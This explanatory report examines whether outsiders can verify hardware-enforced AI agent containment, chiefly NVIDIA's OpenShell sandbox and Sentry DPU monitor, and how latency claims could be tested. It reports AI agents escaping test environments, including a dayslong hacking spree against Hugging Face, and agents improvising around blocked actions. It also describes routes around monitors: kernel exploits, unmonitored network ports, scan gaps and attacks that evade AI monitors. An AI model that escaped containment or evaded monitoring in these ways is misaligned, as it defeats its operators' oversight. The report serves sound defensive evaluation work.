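# Can outside parties verify AI safety enforced by hardware?

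## What does it mean for hardware to enforce limits on an AI system?

Hardware-level enforcement means limiting an AI system through a chip or device that neither the system nor the software around it should be able to change. The technique predates the current wave of AI. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, which uses a security module to keep unauthorized applications off the device, and video games that use a small security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Chip makers are now applying the technique to AI. In September 2026, NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, published a design in which one processor monitors AI agents running on another and cuts them off when they break a rule. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries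 out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Regulators, foreign governments and customers of AI companies might all want to rely on limits enforced by hardware, but few of them made the chip or could understand it by opening it up. Such an outside party, called a verifier, has to work from what it can measure, what it can read and signed statements from others.

### Where the limit sits

Suppose a company wants an agent to read its sales database without sending any of it outside. The company can put this limit in the agent's instructions, and the model's developer can train the model to follow such instructions, but the limit then depends on how the model behaves. In the post that launched its platform, NVIDIA (2026) attributed recent escapes by agents to a combination of tools, time and ambiguous instructions, rather than to any single new ability. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants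 AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that, according to the company, agents stray when they encounter a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or an undefined instruction. Agents often encounter these problems during long jobs.

The company can also run the agent in a sandbox, a software enclosure that controls which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* points out that nobody can simply prompt the agent to disable these restrictions, because they sit outside it. But the sandbox and the agent share a machine and often a kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel can give the agent control of everything that runs on it, including the sandbox.

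Separate hardware is one answer to that weakness. A data processing unit (DPU) is a processor on a server's network path that can inspect and block traffic, and it is separate from the processors that run the workload. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the generation before the one in its agent design, handles 400 gigabits per second, according to NVIDIA's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026). An agent that takes over the server does not automatically control the DPU. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German trade-press article, says the arrangement is meant to keep the monitor working even when the agent has left its sandbox or the host system has been compromised.

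But the phrase "enforced in silicon" can mislead, because the monitor on NVIDIA's DPU is a program. It depends on firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, which the chip's maker usually signs so that the chip can reject altered versions. Moving enforcement to a DPU moves the trust from the server's operating system to another body of code, most of it under one company's control. That may well be a good trade, but the verifier must examine the DPU as well as the server.

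### Who the attacker is

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what access they have and what counts as success. A red team is a group of testers who attack a system with its owner's permission, and its results mean little without the threat model it used. Three types of hardware are called AI enforcement, and they differ most in whom they guard against.

The newest form of hardware enforcement uses separate hardware to contain an AI agent, which means keeping the agent's effects inside a set boundary. NVIDIA's design is the leading example. The attacker here is the agent itself. The company that owns the server wants the limits to hold, so it has no reason to physically tamper with its own equipment.

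Export controls led to another family of limits, on where a chip may be or how its owner may use it. In location verification, servers in known places send the chip a short message and use its reply to calculate the farthest away it could be. CNAS suggests that this could confirm that a chip is not in China. CNAS also describes offline licensing, in which a chip uses up a license as it computes and slows down or stops when the license runs out. The attacker in these cases may be the chip's owner, possibly with government funding. CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms typically lack defenses against a well-resourced attacker with physical access and would need significant hardening.

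The remaining family, protected execution, is meant to prove what software ran without trusting whoever runs the machine. Confidential computing means running work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running, which a remote party can compare with what it expected. Red Hat, a business software company, offers a version for AI agents. Channel Post MEA's *Red Hat and NVIDIA Support a New Class of Autonomous Agents* describes "confidential containers" on NVIDIA hardware, in technology preview, intended to protect an agent even after an attacker has breached another. Proof of what ran becomes a limit only when somebody makes access depend on it. For instance, the owner of some data might release the decryption key only to a chip whose attestation shows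 it is running the approved software.

These families are at very different stages of development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness, from deployable today to speculative, and found that the ones an international treaty would most need, such as counting computation on the chip, are the least mature. Ansari also argues against waiting for tamper-proof hardware and considers tamper-evident hardware a more sensible standard. Tamper-evident hardware may not prevent interference, but it makes interference leave a detectable trace, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use.

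### One forbidden request, step by step

NVIDIA first presented its design on September 28, 2026, as the Open Agent Safety Platform. On October 21 it described a closely related design, the OpenShell Reference Architecture. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes how the work is divided among three kinds of machine. The AI models run on Vera Rubin systems. The program that drives each agent and operates its tools runs on Vera CPUs, inside NVIDIA's open-source sandbox software, OpenShell. A monitor named Sentry runs on BlueField-4 DPUs.

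Suppose an agent assigned to summarize sales figures finds that a tool it needs is missing. It writes a short script to get around the problem and has the script upload the sales file to a public file-sharing site that the company's policy does not list.

The script first has to open a network connection, but it has no network. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the technical documentation for OpenShell, the agent's container has networking switched off when the sandbox runs under Docker, a common tool for isolating programs. When the sandbox runs as a virtual machine, the machine has no network device. A Linux feature intercepts the script's attempt to connect, and the sandbox identifies the program responsible from the system's process records rather than from any name the agent gives. The sandbox then passes the request to the supervisor, a separate component on the trusted side of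 the boundary.

The supervisor is the first enforcement point, a place where the system allows or blocks an action. It compares the request with the policy, finds no permission for the site, and never opens the connection. Ordinarily, no later check is needed. The supervisor can also make finer distinctions. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell* product page, OpenShell can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. The agent holds only placeholders for passwords and access keys, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones on requests that the policy allows. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent, and the system shuts the workload down unless the connection recovers before a deadline.

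The script could also attack the sandbox instead of sending it requests. Taking over the sandbox component would gain the script little, because that component makes no policy decisions and holds no credentials. An outer fence would still block every route except the one to the supervisor. How strong the fence is depends on the setup. A virtual machine without a network device is a strong barrier. On Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across a cluster of servers, the fence is a network rule, and it works only if the cluster enforces such rules.

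A worse case is a script that exploits the kernel and seizes the whole server. Under Docker, the supervisor runs in its own container on that server, so the agent could now bypass or rewrite it. Everything described so far is software on the agent's own machine, and Sentry is meant for when that software fails. NVIDIA (2026) describes DOCA Tower, a gateway on the DPU that inspects traffic between the agent and the outside world in both directions. A summary at the head of the post, which NVIDIA labels as AI-generated, adds that Tower ends the encrypted connection and checks requests against written rules. This matters because a gateway that cannot decrypt a request can inspect little beyond its destination. Another component, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from the DPU. According to the deployment guide for the BlueField-3 version, Argus can list new processes, fingerprint running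 programs and detect connections that give an outsider control of the machine.

Sentry could therefore stop the upload by refusing the request at the gateway. It could also quarantine the agent by cutting it off from networks, tools and data, which NVIDIA says takes milliseconds. The agent's program and the model that chooses its next step are on different machines, and the DPU sits on the only path between them. Sentry could also cut that path, so the agent would receive no further instructions from the model, although a script that was already running could keep running without them.

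NVIDIA's claim concerns the server's only path *to the model*, but a second network card or a management port would be another way out of the server. The operator who installs the server decides whether it has one. Sentry also needs supported hardware, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* calls it an optional layer, so a company can adopt OpenShell without a separate monitor. The design is still changing. In an earlier version, documented in NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside each sandbox, on the agent's side of the boundary, so any tests of that version examined a different design from the present one.

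### Why interest grew in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other developers reported similar escapes, and NVIDIA cited such escapes as a reason for building its platform.

Within days, on July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a serious incident the department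 could order a shutdown, and a company that violated the order could be penalized up to $20 million a day.

The bill does not call for special hardware. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that the "switch" would consist of disabling or throttling several technical processes, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful systems run across many computers, with no single plug to pull. Headlines have also used "kill switch" for NVIDIA's Sentry, which isolates an agent that has crossed a boundary its operator set, whereas the bill is about withdrawing a whole model from service.

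Once a company confirms that it has carried out a shutdown order, the bill requires the department to verify this through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The bill does not require the department to test the shutdown capability before it is needed, though the department might add that requirement when it writes the rules. The bill also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might learn little of what the department found. It excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

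As of November 26, 2026, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. The idea has supporters in both parties. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes Republican Brett Guthrie supporting a kill switch and reports that Oregon's governor has ordered the state to consider one for certain systems it buys.

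### Present, working, and worth enforcing

Much of the public argument about these products fails to separate three questions that need different evidence: whether the mechanism exists, whether it works, and whether the rule it enforces is a good one.

Confirming that the enforcing hardware is present is not trivial. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports NVIDIA's figure that more than 100 organizations are working with its platform's technologies. Sentry is optional, so that figure does not show how many of them have a DPU monitoring their agents. A customer of one of those organizations would need an inventory, an inspection or an attestation to find out whether it has one.

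Building a safety mechanism into hardware may not be enough to enforce a limit. NVIDIA's H100 chips already contain counters that track how much computation they perform, and some proposals would use them to enforce limits on AI training. Ansari rates this as the weakest metering approach against a determined attacker, because firmware can access the counters and they were meant for debugging. Sentry can block what a written rule forbids, but it also uses AI models to judge whether an agent is drifting from its task, and running those models on a separate chip does not make them more accurate. Results from Anthropic, which uses AI monitors without this hardware, suggest how hard the judging is. Axios reports that half of 40 simulated attacks escaped the company's monitoring in all ten trials, and that only eight of the 40 were caught every time. Testers had specially designed those attacks,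 so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower.

The rule that a system enforces can itself be wrong. Biometric Update describes an experiment in which NVIDIA had agents try to obtain write access to a protected code repository, in ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the agents' proposals and wrongly approved one that contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This is evidence that the check works. But if a bad policy had got through, the sandbox would have enforced it correctly, and a red team looking for ways around the sandbox would have found nothing wrong.

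OpenShell's check uses formal logic to test whether a policy stays within boundaries the operator has set, but it cannot test whether those boundaries are the right ones. Hardwareluxx likewise notes that the operator's policies determine what an agent may do, and that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. The standard warning is the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that was designed with a back door to give government officials access to private data. A test confirming that the chip worked as intended would also have confirmed that the back door worked.

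## What do vendors claim, and has anyone independent tested it?

Nobody outside the companies that sell this hardware appears to have published a measurement of how well it works. A search on December 5, 2026 found no independent test of NVIDIA's Sentry, of the speed figures for its BlueField-4 processors, or of the security products that partners run on them. Almost all the published numbers come from NVIDIA. They may well be accurate, but most of the claims are too incomplete for a tester to know what result would contradict them.

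### "In milliseconds"

NVIDIA's most repeated claim is about Sentry, the monitor on the DPU. NVIDIA's September 28 press release said that if an agent tries to move outside its software boundary, Sentry "quarantines and stops it in milliseconds". CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* quotes Justin Boitano, the company's vice president of enterprise AI, making the same claim to reporters that day, and NVIDIA repeated it in October when it announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture. None of these statements includes a number, so a quarantine that takes anywhere from 2 to 900 milliseconds would fit the claim. Hardwareluxx took it to mean a few milliseconds. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* said there were few details yet about what it meant.

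It is also unclear when the timing starts. The press release suggests that it starts when the agent tries to cross the boundary. But NVIDIA's cybersecurity product page describes responding to "detected threats" in milliseconds, which suggests that it starts only after Sentry has detected a threat.

The gap between those two moments could be large, depending on how Sentry detects the problem. If a written rule at the gateway forbids a request, the gateway can refuse it before anything leaves. If Sentry has to find the problem by inspecting the server's memory, the agent may already have acted. The AI models that Sentry uses to detect drift might need several messages to find a pattern. According to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's October technical post, NVIDIA can run these models either inline, where traffic passes through the check, or out of band, where the check happens outside the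 traffic's path. An out-of-band model could take several seconds to reach a verdict, giving the agent time to act, and the claim about detected threats would still be true if Sentry then quarantined the agent in 5 milliseconds.

In the October announcement, NVIDIA also says companies can revoke an agent's access "within seconds" using AI Passport, a product from the business software company ServiceNow that sends policies to OpenShell and Sentry. This is consistent with the claim about milliseconds, because the order to revoke access comes from a separate system and has to reach both the software and the hardware. The slower figure is probably more relevant to a buyer who wants to know how quickly a person can stop an agent.

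NVIDIA says on its BlueField page that Sentry quarantines threats in milliseconds "even if the host is compromised". This is part of a threat model, because it means a test should give the attacker control of the server. But a tester can't determine from this statement whether the attacker may also touch the machine, reach the DPU's management port or use a stolen administrator password.

Boitano also told reporters that, "from what we know," the platform "could have stopped the breach" of Hugging Face if AI labs had been using it early on when they evaluated models. This is plausible, since the agents had to get out of a test environment before they could attack anyone. Checking the claim would require rebuilding that environment, adding NVIDIA's platform and replaying the attack. Whoever writes the platform's policy for this test should not know the route the agents took, because it is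 easy to write a rule that blocks a known attack.

### A thousand times faster than what?

In May 2026, NVIDIA announced security features for Vera BlueField-4 STX, a processor for the storage systems that AI agents read from and write to. NVIDIA says that the product detects threats while software is running "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless runtime solutions". In the security industry, an "agentless" tool monitors a machine without installing a program on it. NVIDIA is therefore comparing its product only with other tools that install nothing on the server, and not with the monitoring programs that many companies install.

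NVIDIA does not name the competing tools, so readers cannot convert the ratio into a time. If a competing tool takes an hour to notice an intruder, a product that is 1,000 times faster would take 3.6 seconds, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal. If the tool takes ten seconds, the product would take 10 milliseconds. The words "up to" weaken the claim further, because one favorable case is enough to make it true, and someone relying on a safety mechanism mostly cares about the unfavorable cases.

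The figure is also older than the hardware. In spring 2025, Ozery wrote in *NVIDIA Brings Cybersecurity to Every AI Factory*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, that DOCA Argus, which reads a server's memory from the DPU, detected threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing agentless solutions. NVIDIA claimed the same multiple about a year later, when it had a new processor and presumably faced improved competitors. The two changes may have canceled out, or NVIDIA may have carried the old number forward without repeating the comparison.

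Ozery also claimed that Argus shows security teams "only real, validated threats" by concentrating on well-known threat actors and eliminating false positives. That may be reasonable for catching human hackers whose methods are familiar, but an AI agent that improvises its way around an obstacle is not a well-known threat actor. In a 2026 post on its DOCA security software, NVIDIA describes a broader approach, in which Argus learns how a type of container normally behaves and looks for deviations. This relies on containers that start from the same image behaving consistently, and agents that write and run their own scripts are likely to be much less consistent. A strict profile would therefore raise false alarms, and a loose one would miss violations. A detection speed means little unless the vendor also publishes how often each of these errors occurs.

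NVIDIA also claims that STX enforces rules on network and file access at up to 800 gigabits per second. That is BlueField-4's maximum network speed, so NVIDIA is in effect claiming that enforcement need not slow the connection. How hard this is to achieve depends on the rules being enforced. Network hardware can check addresses and port numbers very quickly, and NVIDIA says its DOCA Flow component does this kind of filtering directly in the chip's networking circuits. Sentry's gateway, DOCA Tower, must do much more work because it decrypts each request before checking it and encrypts it again afterward. NVIDIA built it on Envoy, an open-source program for handling web traffic. DOCA Vault, which guards files, must identify which program is asking for which file and whether it wants to open, read or write it. A tester who confirmed 800 gigabits per second for simple filtering would therefore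 know very little about the speed of Tower or Vault.

### Protection at no cost

In the September press release, NVIDIA said that OpenShell protects agents "with minimal overhead" on its Vera CPUs, but it gave no figure. A vendor might call a 5% slowdown minimal when a buyer would take the word to mean 1%.

Akamai, a cloud and security company that enforces network rules on BlueField, goes further in *Protecting AI Factories*, which promises "Zero performance overhead" and inspection "without introducing latency". Akamai explains that the DPU does the security work, leaving all of the server's main processors free for AI. The zero-overhead claim could be correct for the main processors, but the DPU costs money and uses power, and inspecting traffic takes some time, even if nobody would notice it. If Akamai promised to keep the delay below a stated number of microseconds, a customer could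 check.

In October, NVIDIA said that monitoring with Sentry "boosts agent capacity by up to 20%". Adding a monitor to a server that had none would not normally let it run more agents, so NVIDIA is probably comparing Sentry with similar security software that runs on the server's own CPU. If that software used one-sixth of the server's capacity, moving it to the DPU would leave room for 20% more agents. A company that already runs such software would benefit, but one that doesn't would gain no capacity and would have to buy the DPU.

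The closest thing to an outside measurement is in NVIDIA's December 1 announcement. NVIDIA says that six security companies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare, have seen AI safety and security models run up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware than on "existing systems". These are separate companies with their own expertise, but they are also NVIDIA's partners, and NVIDIA announced the result without naming the existing systems. The figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show how many violations the models miss.

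### Claims that nothing can get past

Some statements about this hardware are absolute. NVIDIA says in its DOCA post that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the security policies that BlueField enforces. Akamai describes its controls as "immune" to weaknesses in the server. Mike Nicolls, president of SpaceXAI, says in NVIDIA's press release that safety should come from additional controls "the agent can't get past".

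The DPU's separation from the server is an advantage over monitoring software on the server itself. But "cannot" would be true only if the DPU's own software had no exploitable flaw, nobody had misconfigured the DPU, and every route out of the server passed through it.

The last of these conditions depends on how the data center is wired. WWT, a company that designs and installs such systems, says that traffic between the AI chips in a rack travels over NVLink, a direct connection that does not cross a DPU. Some large AI training systems also use InfiniBand, another type of network. Its traffic does not pass directly through BlueField-4, although Argus still collects some information about it. According to WWT, enforcement happens mainly on the Ethernet traffic between racks. NVIDIA's statement is not wrong, since it referred to policies that BlueField enforces, but a customer could easily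 read it as a promise about the whole system.

Testing cannot prove that nobody will ever bypass a control, though one successful attack would refute that claim. Even a long series of failed attacks would show only that those attackers did not succeed with the time and access they had.

### The claims side by side

| Claim | Source and date | Test conditions given with the claim | Compared with | Independent test found by Dec. 5, 2026 |
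|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry "quarantines and stops" an agent "in milliseconds" | NVIDIA, Sept. 28, 2026; repeated Oct. 21 | None | Nothing | None |
| Sentry quarantines threats in milliseconds "even if the host is compromised" | NVIDIA, undated | Attacker controls the server | Nothing | None |
| OpenShell runs on Vera "with minimal overhead" | NVIDIA, Sept. 28, 2026 | None | Not stated | None |
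| Sentry "boosts agent capacity by up to 20%" | NVIDIA, Oct. 21, 2026 | None | Not stated | None |
| Threat detection "up to 1,000x faster" | Ozery, spring 2025; NVIDIA, May 2026 | None | Unnamed "agentless" tools | None |
| Enforcement "at speeds of up to 800Gb/s" | NVIDIA, May 2026 | None | Nothing | None |
| Attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" BlueField-enforced policies | NVIDIA, 2026 | Server or workload compromised | Security software on the server | None |
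| "Zero performance overhead", no added latency | Akamai, undated | None | Not stated | None |
| Safety models run "up to 20x" faster | NVIDIA, Dec. 1, 2026 | Hardware named (Groq 3 LPX) | Unnamed "existing systems" | None |

Partner lists do not show that anyone independent has tested the platform. CBS News reported that the 100-plus organizations on NVIDIA's list are using it, but their involvement can be slight. NVIDIA lists CrowdStrike among the companies integrating their security products with STX, while CrowdStrike wrote that the two companies were "actively exploring" how to feed data from Argus into CrowdStrike's platform. NVIDIA says two European banks, BBVA and Santander, are also exploring the OpenShell architecture. Some of these organizations may have run careful tests before committing, but if so, the results are private.

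### What a tester could get hold of

Whether anyone could check these claims today depends on the product, and OpenShell is easy to check. HotHardware notes that it is free under the permissive Apache license and runs on x86 and Arm, the two main CPU families. A university lab could install it on an ordinary server, run the same jobs with and without it, and publish the first outside figure for its overhead. Testing NVIDIA's claim about overhead on Vera would require a Vera CPU.

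Argus is accessible too, but on older hardware. In January 2026, NVIDIA published instructions for running it on BlueField-3. A tester could open the kind of remote-control connection that Argus is meant to detect and time how long Argus takes to report it. The result would bear more on the 2025 claim than on the claims for BlueField-4.

Sentry is harder to obtain. In September NVIDIA called it a "reference system design", a blueprint for other manufacturers, and listed OpenShell but not Sentry in the availability section of its press release. HotHardware reported at the time that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers. In October NVIDIA said the OpenShell Reference Architecture, which includes Sentry, was "now available". But in the small print of the same announcement, it said that many of the products and features described "remain in various stages" and would be offered "on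 a when-and-if-available basis". NVIDIA's BlueField page directs customers to sellers of BlueField and offers no separate way to buy Sentry. A well-funded customer could apparently get the hardware, and perhaps Sentry too by working with NVIDIA or a server maker such as Dell or HPE. An outsider has no obvious way to buy a single complete system anonymously and test it.

STX is at a similar stage. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* (2026) reported that partners expected to have systems available in the second half of 2026.

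Buying from several manufacturers would complicate testing even if it were easy, because in a reference design the server maker chooses some of the parts and the operator decides on the network layout and the policy. One company's installation might pass a test that another's fails, even if both run the same Sentry software.

### A claim that could fail

NVIDIA's claim that Sentry quarantines agents in milliseconds could be rewritten so that a test might prove it wrong. The numbers below are only illustrations, since NVIDIA has published none:

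> The server has a Vera CPU and a BlueField-4 DPU, and runs listed versions of OpenShell, Sentry and their firmware. The DPU is the server's only network connection. The attacker is an AI agent with full control of the server's operating system, but no physical access and no DPU passwords. While 200 other agents work normally and the network runs at 80% of capacity, the attacker tries to send a marked file to an address the policy does not allow. In at least 99.9% of attempts, the last forbidden packet leaves the server no more than 10 milliseconds after the first. In the same test, Sentry wrongly quarantines no more than one in 10,000 legitimate tasks.

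The threat model gives the agent control of the whole server, which is the situation NVIDIA says Sentry is for. This is a harsher test than keeping the agent inside its sandbox, where OpenShell would probably stop the upload and the test would reveal nothing about Sentry. Excluding physical access is fair here because the server's owner wants the limits to hold.

The configuration has to be specified exactly because the product changes, as it did when NVIDIA moved OpenShell's supervisor. The claim is also narrower than the advertising because it applies only when the DPU is the only connection.

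The workload matters because Sentry may have to compete with heavy traffic for the DPU's processing time. NVIDIA sells BlueField as a processor that takes over networking, storage and security from the server. A quarantine that takes 3 milliseconds on an idle machine could take much longer on a busy one, and an agent in control of the server could create the heavy traffic itself.

A percentile is needed because an average can hide rare, slow responses. If the 99.9th percentile is 10 milliseconds, 999 of every 1,000 quarantines finish within that time. But if each quarantine independently has a 0.1% chance of being late, the chance of at least one late response over 1,000 violations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The percentile also determines how much testing is needed. A tester who sees no late response in about 3,000 attempts can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% would be on time. After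 100 attempts with none late, the tester can be 95% confident only that at least about 97% would be. This assumes that the attempts resemble later violations. A clever attacker would try to make those violations different, so a red team would still have to look for unusual routes.

The pass mark should depend on what the hardware is protecting. At BlueField-4's full speed of 800 gigabits per second, a gigabyte can leave in 10 milliseconds. Few agents could send data that fast, but a password fits in a single packet and would leave in far less time. For passwords, the only useful pass mark is that nothing leaves, so the gateway has to block the request, and the speed of the quarantine is irrelevant. A 10-millisecond quarantine might be fast enough to stop an agent that is copying a large database or working through a list of other machines to attack.

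Without the limit on wrongful quarantines, a monitor could pass by cutting off every agent at the first unusual packet, which would be extremely fast but useless.

### How this compares with the rest of the industry

Makers of AI agents disclose little outside testing either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Leon Staufer and colleagues, February 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index records what companies disclose, so some of those 23 may have had confidential outside tests. It also doesn't cover the hardware that is supposed to contain agents. Still, a company that relies on an untested monitor to contain an untested agent has no independent evidence about either.

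NVIDIA has a reasonable defense. It announced Sentry less than ten weeks before the search, and a serious outside test could easily take longer than that to arrange, run and write up. There is also no accepted benchmark for quarantining AI agents. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the company's press release that the platform brings together industry, researchers and public-sector organizations to "align on evaluation methods", among other aims. NVIDIA also started the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations governed by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. One of the alliance's projects is an exchange for sharing findings about AI security.

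NVIDIA has also made part of the system easy to examine. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* argues that open tools let many defenders inspect, test and improve the controls around agents. This argument is strong for OpenShell, because anyone can read its code and try to break it. NVIDIA's code repository experiment also came with more detail about its conditions than any claim in the table, though the experiment tested OpenShell's policy checks and not Sentry.

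The defense is weaker for the older claims. Argus has been on the market in some form since 2025, so NVIDIA has had more than a year and a half to name the tools it says Argus beats by a factor of 1,000. NVIDIA could also publish the conditions behind its figures without an outside laboratory or an industry standard. If engineers measured Sentry's quarantine time before the company advertised it in milliseconds, they already know which server they used, what the agent did and how many times they ran the test.

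## How could outsiders test a claim about latency?

To test a claim about speed, an outsider has to measure containment latency, the time from the forbidden action to the last effect that escapes. A vendor can easily quote the time for a single step instead, but a monitor that cuts off an AI agent in a few milliseconds may still have let it work for an hour beforehand.

### Where the time goes

Suppose an agent has taken control of a server and opens a connection to a machine outside the company. A monitor on the DPU inspects the server's memory, finds the connection, classifies it as a violation and blocks it. The times in this table are invented for illustration.

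| Stage | What happens | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The agent opens the connection | – |
| Signal | A scan of the server's memory picks up the connection | 600 ms |
| Decision | Written rules and an AI model judge it a violation | 1,240 ms |
| Block | The DPU starts dropping the agent's packets | 4 ms |
| Last escape | Packets already past the block reach the network | 1 ms |

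The total is 1,845 milliseconds. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 4-millisecond quarantine even though the agent had more than 400 times as long to do damage. NVIDIA's claim of "millisecond-scale" quarantine for Sentry is ambiguous in the same way.

The wait for a signal depends partly on the customer. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, the manual for the part of Sentry that reads memory, Argus scans repeatedly, and the operator sets the pause between scans in minutes, seconds or milliseconds. The guide lists no default. If the pause is one second, the wait after an action at a random moment is half a second on average and one second at most, plus the time the scan takes. A program that starts and finishes between two scans might go undetected.

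The decision can involve other machines and other companies. In an older edition of the guide, NVIDIA explained that Argus can export its findings to a separate security system for "correlation and automated response". The storage company VAST has outlined a design that hands some enforcement to NVIDIA's storage processor and uses CrowdStrike's software to update the policies, according to Lockwood, a storage specialist who helped create the design. Blocking may also be a separate step. WWT says that after Argus detects a threat, the software that steers traffic on the DPU "can be programmed" to stop it, so somebody has to set that up. Sentry may have a shorter route for some violations, but a tester would have to time it to find out.

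An accurate latency measurement for one component can reveal little about the total. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton senior thesis, Forzani (2026) designed a circuit that disables or slows a graphics chip when it receives a secret 64-byte message from a trusted monitor. The circuit takes about 1,376 clock cycles to check that the message is genuine and not a replay of an old one. At an assumed one billion cycles per second, the check takes 1.4 microseconds, so it could run about 7,000 times in 10 milliseconds. But this figure excludes the time the monitor takes to make its decision and send the message. Forzani also tried hiding the message in ordinary English sentences, which the chip can decode only by running a language model. That decoding would probably take far longer than the check.

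The attack on Hugging Face shows how long the stages before a block can take. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice its agent's dayslong hacking spree until after somebody had notified the FBI. If detection takes a day, whether the block then takes 10 seconds or 10 milliseconds makes no practical difference. A monitor like Sentry might have raised an alert much sooner, but a test that starts timing at the alert couldn't show that.

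### Blocking before or after release

An inline control decides before it releases anything. NVIDIA says DOCA Vault works this way, evaluating each file request before the program gets access to the data. If Vault takes 50 milliseconds to refuse a request, the program waits but nothing leaks. Argus only observes and raises alerts, so the agent can keep acting until something else responds.

"Latency" therefore has two meanings in this market: the delay a product adds to normal traffic, which is part of its overhead, and the time it takes to stop a breach. Akamai's promise of no added latency is about the first. A product could keep that promise and still take a minute to stop a breach.

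An inline control may also detect a violation too late to block it. A gateway that forwards a long upload piece by piece could release the first half before it reaches the forbidden passage, so a tester should put the marked text at the start of some files and the end of others. Vault relies on Argus to identify the program behind each request. If that information comes from the last memory scan, it may be out of date, and an agent might swap in a different program before the next scan.

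Connections that are already open need a separate test. Network hardware often checks the start of a connection, then passes the rest automatically using a stored decision. The configuration in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 deployment guide turns on this kind of handling. An agent could open a permitted connection early and misuse it later, so the tester should measure how quickly a new rule stops traffic that the hardware is already passing.

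### What can leave in 10 milliseconds

The most data that can leave during the window is the link's speed multiplied by the window's length. BlueField-3 handles 400 gigabits per second, so up to 4 gigabits, or 500 megabytes, can leave in 10 milliseconds. Up to 5 gigabytes can leave in 100 milliseconds, and up to 50 gigabytes in one second.

An ordinary upload would send far less data than that limit. Under TCP, the usual method for sending files over the internet, the sender first has to complete a handshake with the receiver. If a round trip takes 20 milliseconds, a quarantine that takes effect 10 milliseconds after the first packet would end the connection before any of the file left. After the handshake, the sender typically starts with about ten packets, or 15 kilobytes, and speeds up as the receiver confirms their arrival. But an agent that controls the server's operating system can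 send at full speed without waiting for replies. A tester should try both methods and report them separately, because the ordinary upload will make the product look much better.

A single harmful command needs almost no bandwidth. The 21-character database command "DROP TABLE customers;" deletes a table of customer records, and cutting off the agent afterward does not restore it. At 400 gigabits per second, a full-size packet of 1,500 bytes takes 30 nanoseconds to send, so more than 300,000 fit into 10 milliseconds.

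Some effects also continue after the agent's last packet. If the agent uses its 10 milliseconds to start a copy of itself on a rented server elsewhere, the copy will keep running, and the company's equipment won't record what it does. For commands like these, the tester should count how many got out, since even one may be too many.

### Recording the escape from outside

NVIDIA's BlueField-3 guide includes a simple check that Argus is working. The operator runs a command that does nothing for 100 seconds, then logs in to the DPU and looks for that command in Argus's log. This is a reasonable way to check an installation, but it gives Argus up to 100 seconds to find the command and doesn't measure how long Argus took.

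A tester who calculated the delay from the log could also get the wrong answer. The Argus manual defines a connection's creation time as when it was "first observed". If Argus takes two seconds to find a connection, the recorded creation time will be two seconds late. Subtracting it from the time of the alert would make the detection look almost instant.

An independent test needs a packet recorder on the cable between the DPU and the network. An optical splitter can send the recorder a copy of all traffic on the cable, and neither the agent nor the DPU can alter that copy. At 400 gigabits per second, a full recording would take up 50 gigabytes per second, so the recorder should keep only the packets addressed to the forbidden destination. Numbering those packets in order makes it easy to identify the last one that got out.

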